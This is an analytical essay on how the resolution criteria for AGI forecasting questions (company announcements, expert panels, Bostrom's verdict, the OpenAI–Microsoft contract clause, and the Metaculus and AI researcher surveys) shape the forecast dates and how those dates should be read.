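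Companies also have reasons to avoid the word. A listed company that makes a false official claim may face lawsuits from shareholders, so it has good reason to add a qualifier like "for many tasks" on an earnings call. Declaring AGI could also bring demands for regulation, or an awkward comparison with the company's own definition. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web. That would make it hard for OpenAI to celebrate AGI in the same week.

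These motives can change while a prediction-market contract is open. Declaring AGI once had legal consequences under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, so OpenAI's lawyers would have wanted a say in any announcement. Now that those consequences have been removed, OpenAI has less reason to hold back. The contract's price could therefore rise because the Microsoft agreement was amended, even if nobody's view of AI had changed.

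Employees of AI companies may know about an announcement in advance. Drew reports that companies are scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information. Kalshi's any-company contract bars trading by anyone with such information and by employees of the organisations on its list of sources. That list includes the company making the announcement, so the ban seems to cover its whole staff. An executive at a small listed firm would have an even greater advantage than an employee with inside information, since one press release from the firm could decide the result.

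Some readers have reason to forecast whether a company will call its system AGI. A rival's press office might want to prepare for the announcement, as might a lawyer whose client has signed a contract that mentions AGI. For readers more interested in the effects of AI, the economist Basil Halperin suggests looking at interest rates instead. He told Roytburg that each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about one point to real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. If investors expected AGI to raise growth to 10 percent, real rates would be close to 10 percent too.

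Real interest rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of the rise to spending on data centres. But he also cites work by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases. Interest rates are an imprecise way to date AGI because many things besides AI affect them, but an executive can't move them much by claiming that AGI has arrived.

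## Letting a panel or a contract decide

Executives have a commercial interest in what they say about AGI, and lists of tests go out of date. A question writer can avoid both problems by having independent judges decide after they have seen the machines. This is called panel resolution, even if there is only one judge. Forecasters then have to predict how the judges will rule as well as how the technology will develop.

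### One philosopher's word

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on questions about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and could revise their forecasts until 31 October. One question asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 or 2100. Bostrom is a philosopher best known for *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about the dangers of machines that outthink people. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the median forecasts:

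| Group | Number who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

If the chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2100, it reaches 50 percent in about 2077 for the superforecasters and 2056 for all experts, a group that includes specialists in nuclear war and disease. There were only five AI experts, so their median is one person's answer. The standard deviation of their forecasts roughly tripled during the tournament, while the superforecasters' fell by 42 percent.

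Naming Bostrom as the judge removes the need for a list of tests. He can consider whatever evidence exists at the time, including weaknesses nobody had thought of in 2022. He has no AI model to sell, and anyone who wants a ruling can ask him.

Bostrom was born in 1973, so he would be 117 if AGI arrived in 2090. A question that runs to 2100 needs a rule for choosing his successor, who may have a different idea of AGI. Institutions may not last longer. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, closed in April 2024, so a question that named the institute as judge instead of Bostrom would have lost its judge in less than two years.

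Bostrom could also change his idea of AGI as other people use the word more loosely, or hesitate because he knows his answer will settle a well-known question. The tournament was about existential risk, and if AGI killed everyone within days of its arrival, Bostrom would probably have no chance to affirm that it existed. A forecaster who feared this should have entered a lower number than one who expected the same machine on the same date but thought it would be harmless.

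The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasters, so they used reciprocal scoring for long-run questions, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. To score well, a participant therefore had to predict how other forecasters would predict Bostrom's opinion of AI.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants about AGI directly. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world just as profoundly. The median superforecaster gave this a 13 percent chance by 2070, and the median AI expert gave it 20 percent. Both figures are lower than the same groups' forecasts that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, even though that deadline is twenty years earlier.

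Many participants may have expected Bostrom to say "yes" long before AI could replace all workers, which would be reasonable because he could accept a much lower standard. But the two sets of answers are not strictly comparable. The later survey had 78 superforecasters, more than twice as many as answered the Bostrom question, and offered no reward for accuracy. Its answers were also inconsistent. About 26 percent of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, yet about 38 percent agreed that it would arise within 50 years (by the end of 2072). Two extra years can't explain that difference, so some of the gap between the Bostrom forecasts and the direct ones probably comes from the form of the question rather than from Bostrom's role.

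The forecast for 2030 will be the first to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives reason to think that the superforecasters' 1 percent is too low. On four AI benchmarks whose results were known by then, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent for AI experts. For example, they had put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and AI systems did so in July of that year. This evidence is indirect, however, because a system could reach that standard without convincing Bostrom that it is an AGI.

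### A vote of several hundred experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) relies on many judges instead of one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 specialists in AI policy and 60 superforecasters. In the eighth wave of the survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It also asked in which year this would happen, if it does.

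The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI for this question as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, across all sectors, it can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks that person performs. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
- The cost of running it is no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour.

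LEAP's definition is stricter than Expert AGI on Google DeepMind's scale, which also uses the 90th percentile but only for most tasks. LEAP's applies to every occupation, so a system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers would fail if it was only as good as an average speech therapist. The 2025 baseline keeps the standard from rising as professionals get better tools.

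The cost condition is looser. If a professional charges $100 for a piece of work, the AI can cost $500 and still qualify, although few employers would pay that much. An equally capable system would not count if a company kept it for its own research instead of putting it on sale.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047. Because these dates assume that a majority forms in time, they are earlier than unconditional medians would be. The median expert in the same wave expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon in 2030. AI has probably already reached it, which is a reason to suspect that these dates are too late as well.

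A majority vote protects a question against one judge's odd opinions. If three judges each have an 80 percent chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. With hundreds of such judges, the majority would hardly ever be wrong. But panellists read the same news and try the same products, so many of them could make the same mistake. None of them could test an AI in every occupation, so most would have to vote on a general impression, and the exact percentages in the definition might make little difference to the result.

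The panel may also end long before the deadline. LEAP began in June 2025 as a three-year project, with monthly surveys planned through 2028. For a vote in 2050, someone would have to keep it going or recruit a new panel, and the choice of members could affect the outcome. The mix of professions may matter less than expected, though. In LEAP's first three waves, the institute compared the forecasts of its four kinds of expert in pairs and found significant differences in only 7.8 percent of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5 percent. But experts who make similar forecasts could still disagree about whether a given machine is an AGI.

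### Predicting the vote or predicting the event

An earlier LEAP question led to a dispute over what such forecasts mean. In LEAP's first wave, in summer 2025, the institute described three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any software engineer and develops cures for cancer. The institute reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance.

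The survey had instead asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the online discussion site EA Forum, pointed out the discrepancy. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, then showed that someone with a single belief about AI should answer the two questions quite differently.

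Suppose a forecaster thinks that rapid progress has a 23 percent chance, and that the panel might misjudge it. If progress is rapid, there is a 90 percent chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer. If progress is not rapid, there is still a 20 percent chance. The total chance that "rapid" wins the vote is:

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

The forecaster should therefore answer 36 percent to a question about the vote and 23 percent to a question about AI. The answers would differ even if the panel did not lean towards "rapid". If it had a 10 percent chance of being wrong in either case, the answer to the question about the vote would be 28 percent, because slow futures are more likely than rapid ones, which makes mistaken votes for "rapid" more likely than mistaken votes against it.

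A question about the share of panellists is different again, since the answer is not a probability at all. With round numbers close to titotal's, suppose the forecaster expects 85 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20 percent to choose it otherwise. The best single answer depends on the scoring rule:

| What the survey asks for | Best answer from the same forecaster |
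|---|---|
| The chance that progress will be rapid | 23% |
| The chance that "rapid" will be the most common vote, if the panel is wrong one time in ten | 28% |
| The same, if the panel leans towards "rapid" | 36% |
| The share of panellists who will choose "rapid", scored by squared error | 35% |
| The same, scored by absolute error | 20% |

LEAP used squared error, which penalizes large misses heavily, so the best answer was the average of the possible outcomes, 0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 20, or about 35 percent. Under absolute error, the best answer would have been the median outcome, the 20 percent expected when progress isn't rapid.

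Under these assumptions, a forecaster who expects 23 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" must think rapid progress has less than a 5 percent chance, because 20 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" even if progress were not rapid. Different assumptions about the panel would imply a different probability, and the survey didn't ask respondents what they assumed. The published figure therefore can't be converted into a probability of rapid progress.

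Probably few respondents did this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. One superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, said he had misread it. If some people gave their own probability and others predicted the vote, the 23 percent average combines answers to different questions.

Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even the "slow" one had robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, with occasional human help. Anyone who expected less still had to predict votes for the three scenarios. The instruction to choose the "best" match makes this workable, but calling this much "slow" may lead people to expect more progress.

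The institute corrected its report in three places, along with the post that introduced LEAP. The new wording says that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario and 28 percent the slow one. The institute kept the question's design, which its researchers defended. They argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a direct question could not be scored, but a prediction of the panel's votes can be. The economist Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that asking respondents to predict the panel can separate their private views from expert opinion. Someone who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still make a useful prediction of what his colleagues will say. Karger also thought the error had little effect on the report's main findings, which is fair, since it affected one question out of 18.

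The defence justifies asking about the vote, but not reporting the result as a belief about AI. Bob's prediction of how his colleagues will vote doesn't show what he expects from AI, or whether he trusts their judgement. titotal proposes asking for the probability of the event first, then asking a second question about the panel that can be scored. This would lengthen an already long survey, but readers would get the figure they want and researchers could still check the panel's accuracy.

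The Wave 8 question on AGI is better designed because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, but the answer is still a forecast of a vote. Someone who is certain that AGI will exist by 2100, but sees a 20 percent chance that the panel will have disbanded or will refuse to recognise it, should answer 80 percent. Someone who trusts the panel completely and gives AGI itself an 80 percent chance should give the same answer.

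The institute's summary again blurs the distinction. Its heading says that most experts expect "AGI" before 2100 without mentioning the vote, although the text below describes the question correctly. A footnote also defines AGI as a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition compares AI with the best person instead of the 90th percentile, and it omits the cost limit and the requirement to cover every occupation. Anyone who quotes the 2050 date should take the definition from the main text and say that the forecast is about the panel's vote.

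### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 in return for rights to some of its technology, which OpenAI described as "pre-AGI". OpenAI later stated on its website that "the board determines when we've attained AGI", according to CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*. Once the board of OpenAI's nonprofit decided that a new system was AGI, Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover it.

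The contract used the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which is too vague for a contract of this size. OpenAI's board, which would decide whether the definition had been met, was not neutral, because declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI could have kept the company's most valuable technology from its largest investor.

A later, undisclosed agreement from 2023 reportedly tied AGI to profits. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information that OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. At the time, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder. If it made a $5 billion profit that year and doubled its profit every year, the total would pass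 $100 billion in 2033.

The $100 billion figure made the clause look more precise than it was. Accountants can add up past profits, but the word "ability" would have required someone to estimate what a system could earn in the future, which depends on competitors and prices as well as intelligence. A brilliant system might never earn $100 billion if rivals copied it within months, and a mediocre chatbot could earn that much from advertising if enough people used it. The threshold benefited Microsoft because OpenAI could not cut it off by declaring AGI before the systems could produce the investors' full return.

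On 28 October 2025 the two companies announced that OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration. The announcement (OpenAI, 2025) did not list the panel's members or specify a test. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process for deciding were unchanged, but they did not publish either.

The panel could only respond to a declaration, so OpenAI still decided when the process would start. A lot of money depended on the verdict. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, and would continue until the panel verified AGI. If OpenAI's sales were $30 billion a year, that share would be $6 billion, so each month of deliberation would have added about $500 million to what it owed. The experts would have had to settle a question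 that researchers can't agree on, with two very rich companies looking for grounds to challenge their answer.

They never had to. On 27 April 2026, after six months, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that does not mention AGI. It makes the revenue payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that the clause had gone. The main terms changed as follows:

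| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights for Microsoft | Until AGI | None |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
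| Microsoft's revenue payments to OpenAI | 20 percent of its sales of OpenAI models through Azure, its cloud service | None |

Microsoft's income from OpenAI no longer stops if OpenAI is judged to have reached AGI early, for example in 2027, although the cap limits the total. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own sales. In return, it immediately gave up the exclusivity it would otherwise have kept until AGI.

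For OpenAI, the most valuable change was probably the freedom to sell through any cloud provider without first persuading a panel. According to The Decoder, the negotiations began because OpenAI planned to offer products on Amazon's cloud and Microsoft feared that this would break their contract. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI also knows the latest date its payments can end. Under the old terms, the payments could have continued well past 2030 if AGI had taken longer than expected or the panel had been hard to convince.

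We can't infer from the new date when either company expects AGI. Suppose Microsoft feared a panel verdict in 2028, while OpenAI expected none before 2034. Ending the payments in 2030 would then suit both, since Microsoft would be paid for two years longer than it feared and OpenAI would pay for four years fewer than it expected. If their expectations were reversed, both would lose by choosing 2030, but either might accept it in exchange for the cap or the right to sell on other clouds.

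The clause was originally meant to keep AGI out of an ordinary commercial licence. Most of that protection ended in October 2025, when Microsoft secured rights to models built after AGI, and the later change removed the rest. OpenAI's *Our structure* now describes the nonprofit board's powers without giving the board a role in deciding when AGI exists.

The companies dropped the clause during a dispute about cloud services, before any panel had ruled, so its removal is only weak evidence that a panel could not have decided whether AGI had been reached. They could drop AGI from the contract because they had used it mainly to determine when rights and payments would end, and fixed dates can do that instead. A forecasting question can't replace AGI with a fixed date, because forecasters are trying to predict when AGI will arrive.

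## How far the criteria move the forecast

Recent forecasts put the median date for AGI from 2027 to 2116. Different criteria for AGI explain some of this spread. The rest comes from who made the forecast, when they made it and how they were asked.

AI researchers gave the latest date. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, and asked in October 2023 when machines would be able to do all human work. National security professionals expect AGI much sooner. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, their median best guess is 2032. The table compares these surveys with the other main forecasts:

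| What has to happen | Who answered | When | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers than on the best human ones | AI Futures Project | November 2026 | 2027 |
| Weak AGI question | About 1,800 Metaculus forecasters | Second half of 2026 | September 2027 |
| Any company announces AGI | Kalshi traders | June 2026 | Before 2029 |
| Strong AGI question | About 1,900 Metaculus forecasters | Second half of 2026 | November 2030 |
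| AGI | National security professionals | Published September 2026 | 2032 |
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 1,714 AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047 |
| Most LEAP panellists agree that AGI exists | LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| The same | LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | Tournament experts | 2022 | About 2056 |
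| The same | Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | About 2077 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 774 AI researchers | October 2023 | 2116 |

Most pairs of rows differ in several ways at once, so they don't show that a change of definition alone can move the AGI forecast by 89 years. The two Metaculus rows come closest to differing only in their criteria, followed by the two rows from October 2023.

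### One platform, one day

On one day in the second half of 2026, the Metaculus medians were 3 September 2027 for weak AGI and 8 November 2030 for strong AGI. The platform, the scoring and the day's news were the same for both, so most of the 38-month gap should come from the difference in criteria. Some of it may come from differences between the two groups of forecasters, which probably overlap heavily but are not identical.

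Records of that copy give two dates, 26 July and 26 October 2026. July fits better because the lower quartile for weak AGI was 23 September 2026, so a forecast from late October would have put a quarter of the probability on dates that had already passed. October is still possible because the rules allow a judge to backdate the answer. The date doesn't affect the comparison, since both medians come from the same copy.

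Thirty-eight months is a modest difference compared with the uncertainty about strong AGI. The middle half of that forecast spanned eight and a half years, from 26 March 2028 to October 2036. The gap is also an imperfect measure of how much harder the strong tests are, because both medians include the wait for someone to run the tests, and that wait may differ between an obscure Atari game and a robot building a model car.

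### The same questions over time

Metaculus has kept the central criteria of both questions largely fixed, although each seems to have lost a clause. The medians have moved a good deal anyway:

| Date of copy | Weak AGI | Strong AGI | Months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | – | 1 January 2032 | – |
| Early 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 4 April 2030 | 40 |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 | 63 |
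| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – | – |
| March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | September 2032 | 53 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | 56 |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 38 |

The second row is approximate. Judging by the number of forecasters, the copies of the weak and strong questions are both from early 2025, but they may be some weeks apart.

Metaculus forecasters moved their median date for strong AGI 27 months later between early 2025 and August 2025, then about 27 months earlier at some point after 20 June 2026. A reader who quoted the June 2026 figure that autumn could have been off by more than two years, even with exactly the right definition.

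The median forecast for weak AGI was about 20 months away in August 2025 and 24 months away the following June. The predicted date had moved about 14 months later in 10 months, even though AI was improving quickly. Perhaps forecasters had begun to doubt that anyone would run the missing tests, but the median alone can't show why.

Across all these copies, the median forecast for weak AGI varied by 18 months and the median for strong AGI by 34. The gap between the two medians ranged from 38 to 63 months. The choice of definition has therefore mattered more than the choice of month, though only slightly more for strong AGI. Because the gap varied by 25 months, adding a fixed number of years to a weak AGI date does not reliably give the strong AGI date.

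Some of the movement may come from new forecasters rather than changed minds. The strong question had 1,437 forecasters in late December 2024 and about 1,900 by mid-2026, and Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight.

### Every task or every occupation

Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, chance decided, which makes it the strongest evidence on wording. The survey gave some researchers, picked at random, a question about tasks and gave others a question about occupations:

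- **Tasks:** when will "unaided machines" be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers? The survey calls this high-level machine intelligence.
- **Occupations:** when will it be possible to build machines that do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers? The survey calls this full automation of labor.

Both questions told respondents to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both also told them to think about what would be feasible and not about what people would adopt. The surveys of 2016 and 2022 asked nearly the same things, with these results:

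| Survey | Tasks, 10% chance | Occupations, 10% chance | Tasks, 50% chance | Occupations, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023, the two groups' dates for a 50% chance were 69 years apart. The groups should have had about the same mix of optimists and pessimists, so the difference has to come from the questions.

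This result is strange because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, so the milestone for occupations should come no later than the one for tasks. No researcher answered both questions, so the inconsistency is in the group's forecasts rather than any individual's.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but suggest several possibilities. People may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". They may have answered about adoption despite being instructed not to. Only people given the tasks question were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupations group had also just forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job likely to be among the last to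 be automated. Thinking about those jobs first may well have led them to choose later dates. Random assignment lets us attribute the difference in answers to the whole set of questions, but not to any particular part of it.

The size of the gap also depends on the probability chosen. For a 10 percent chance, the 2023 dates were only ten years apart. This is partly due to how the survey combines its answers. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. If 30 percent of respondents think full automation is almost impossible this century, the other 70 percent must average 71 percent before the combined curve reaches 50. A few more doubters can therefore delay the 50 percent date by decades while hardly changing the 10 percent date. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of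 labor*, a LessWrong discussion, also points out that the occupation dates vary much more from survey to survey.

A second random split varied how the question was asked. Half the researchers gave the years by which they expected a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of the milestone, and the other half gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. For tasks, the first group's answers implied a 50 percent chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. The published date of 2047 thus combines estimates of about 2040 and 2057 from people who had read the same definition. Grace and colleagues weighted the two forms equally because they don't know which is more accurate.

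The forecast also depends on how analysts process the survey answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reworks the same answers, fitting and combining the curves differently. According to *Experts’ AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, Adamczewski's preferred summary pools tasks and occupations, and its median expert gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, compared with 50 percent by 2047 in the original headline. Either figure could honestly be quoted as "the AI researchers' forecast."

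Substantive differences in the criteria can still have a large effect when the same people answer. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) surveyed people at AI conferences in the summer of 2018 about several thresholds. The median forecast gave AI an even chance of being able to automate 90 percent of current human tasks in 25 years and 99 percent in 50 years. "Most tasks" could mean either threshold, so question writers have good reason to avoid the word "most".

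AI researchers were surveyed again in 2024, but the results do not appear to be public. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for recent data in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". The 2023 dates are now quite old. Researchers then thought AI would need 22 years to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, and it took about three. A new survey would probably give earlier dates for both questions, but the puzzling gap between them has appeared in three surveys and may well appear in a fourth.

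### Converting LEAP's date

LEAP's estimate of 2050 is not directly comparable with a Metaculus median, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to name a year assuming that a majority forms before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. A Metaculus forecast includes the possibility that AGI comes very late or never, though in August 2025 forecasters put only 1.4 percent of the probability for strong AGI beyond 2199.

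To compare the two, multiply LEAP's conditional chance for each year by 0.8:

Chance of a majority by year Y = 0.8 × (chance by year Y, assuming a majority before 2100)

For the left side to be 50 percent, the conditional chance has to be 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 percent. Experts gave 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Since 62.5 is halfway between 50 and 75, a straight line puts the date halfway between those years:

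2050 + ½ × 15 = 2057.5

The median that accounts for the chance of no majority is therefore about 2057. The lower quartile moves less, from 2039 to about 2042. The upper quartile moves from 2065 to about 2091 if the curve rises in a straight line to 100 percent in 2100. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a conditional median of 2047. If their curve has a similar shape, their median moves to about 2054.

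The straight line is a simplification. The experts' curve rises from 25 to 50 percent in 11 years and from 50 to 75 percent in the next 15. Because it is flattening, it probably crosses 62.5 percent a little before 2057.

Combining medians is a bigger problem, because the median chance and the median year can come from different people. Here are three invented experts. The last column assumes that each conditional curve rises in a straight line from its median year to 100 percent in 2100:

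| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Median year, if it happens | Median year, allowing for none |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2040 | 2100 |
| B | 80% | 2060 | 2070 |
| C | 95% | 2050 | 2053 |

The median chance is B's 80 percent and the median year is C's 2050. Combining them gives about 2062, but the median of the last column is 2070. The institute could avoid this error by converting each expert's answers before taking the median. Without the individual answers, 2057 is a reasonable estimate, but it could be off by several years in either direction.

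The conversion widens the gap between LEAP's experts and the strong AGI question from about 20 years to about 27, although nobody's view of AI has changed. It is hard to say how much of the 27 years comes from the criteria. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, which should make its date earlier than the date for a definition that requires a robot. But it also requires the AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation, which should make the date later. It also uses the word "occupation", which was associated with much later dates in the survey of AI researchers.

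### Who answers, when and how

Some comparisons change one thing and hold most others fixed:

| What changes | What stays the same | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria: weak or strong AGI | Platform and day | 38 months |
| Criteria: 90 or 99 percent of tasks | Respondents and date | 25 years |
| Wording: tasks or occupations | Date, with random groups | 69 years |
| Form: give a year or give a probability | Definition and date, with random groups | 17 years |
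| Date: 2022 or 2023 | Definition of the tasks question | 13 years |
| People: AI researchers who took their first degree in Asia or elsewhere | Definition and date | 11 years |
| People: LEAP's experts or its superforecasters | Definition and date | 3 years |

Differences in years are hard to compare across groups, because a group that expects AGI in 2060 can move its forecast 17 years earlier, which a group that expects it in 2030 can't easily do. Still, changes to a question's wording and form that leave the milestone roughly the same have moved answers by decades. A late date for a strict definition is therefore weak evidence that the strictness caused it.

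The effect of time is easiest to see when researchers survey the same people again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that recontacted AI researchers surveyed in 2016. Their combined forecast for when machines would do every task moved from 2062 to 2076, which now looks like a move in the wrong direction. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and in the 2023 survey the date moved forward to 2047.

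LEAP's experts have changed their forecasts less in 2026. In summer 2025 and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 of its experts and superforecasters how large AI's impact would be by 2040. They answered on forecaster Nate Silver's scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and 74 percent of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. The question doesn't mention AGI, so a change in what people mean by the term can't have affected their answers.

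The effect of who answers varies in size and direction. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected Bostrom's verdict about two decades later than experts did, but in LEAP they expect the panel's verdict three years earlier than experts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. These errors are a reason to discount the later dates in the table, whatever definition they use.

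Survey respondents also select themselves. Only 15 percent of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to answer as the average person contacted, though seniority made little difference to views about extinction. The Institute for Security and Technology ran its survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI. People who already worry about AI may have been more willing to reply.

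Forecasts usually differ for several reasons at once, and then no calculation can separate the effects. National security professionals forecast 2032 and LEAP's experts forecast 2050, in reports published within months of each other. The professions, definitions and question formats all differ, so nobody can say how many of those 18 years come from the definition. *Forecasting AGI* suggests that resolution criteria may explain why Manifold's markets and Metaculus give different dates. This is plausible, because the Manifold markets it describes require a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. But the two sites also have different users and incentives. To test the explanation, someone would have to give both groups both definitions.

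### Definitions and disagreement about risk

People who worry about AI and people who don't may be imagining different machines when they hear "AGI", which could in principle account for a large disagreement. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk of human extinction is 1 percent a year for the first five years after AI can do all office work, and 0.1 percent a year after that. If AGI means AI that can do all office work, the forecaster should put the risk over the five years after AGI at about 5 percent. If AGI must also be able to build a model car, and that takes another seven years to achieve, the forecaster should answer 0.5 percent. The stricter definition gives a lower estimate because its five years begin after the most dangerous period, and because it excludes any future in which people died out before AI could build the car.

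Metaculus has a whole family of questions that begin "Five years after AGI". Each one inherits a definition of AGI, so its answer depends on when that definition starts the clock. In the second half of 2026 the medians included:

| Five years after AGI | Median | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are extinct | 1% chance | 168 |
| Human mind uploading has happened | 4.5% chance | 85 |
| World economic growth | 7.4% a year | 35 |
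| Share of the US population in work | 39.7% | 28 |

Based on the median forecasts, the five years end in September 2032 if they start with weak AGI and in November 2035 if they start with strong AGI. A reader who sees only the title can't tell which case the 1 percent refers to. The employment forecast is also very uncertain, with quartiles at 17.7 and 55.6 percent. Some forecasters may be imagining a much more capable AGI than others.

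Another Metaculus question asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and its median is 28.1. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for strong AGI. Medians from different groups can't strictly be added, and the quartiles run from 8 months to nearly ten years. But taken at face value, the forecasts put superintelligence before strong AGI. That order makes some sense if the robotics requirement is the main thing delaying strong AGI, and it means that "after strong AGI" could mean "after superintelligence".

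Extinction forecasts have another weakness, unrelated to definitions. Forecasters would not survive to collect points for a correct "yes", so the scoring gives them no reason to enter a high probability.

The best evidence on whether definitions explain the disagreement comes from a study in which both sides used the same definition. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI and tried to find out why. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a median 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. Yet the groups nearly agreed on the chance of powerful AI by 2100, defined as AI that exceeds human mental performance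 in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. The sceptics put it at 90 percent and the concerned group at 88 percent.

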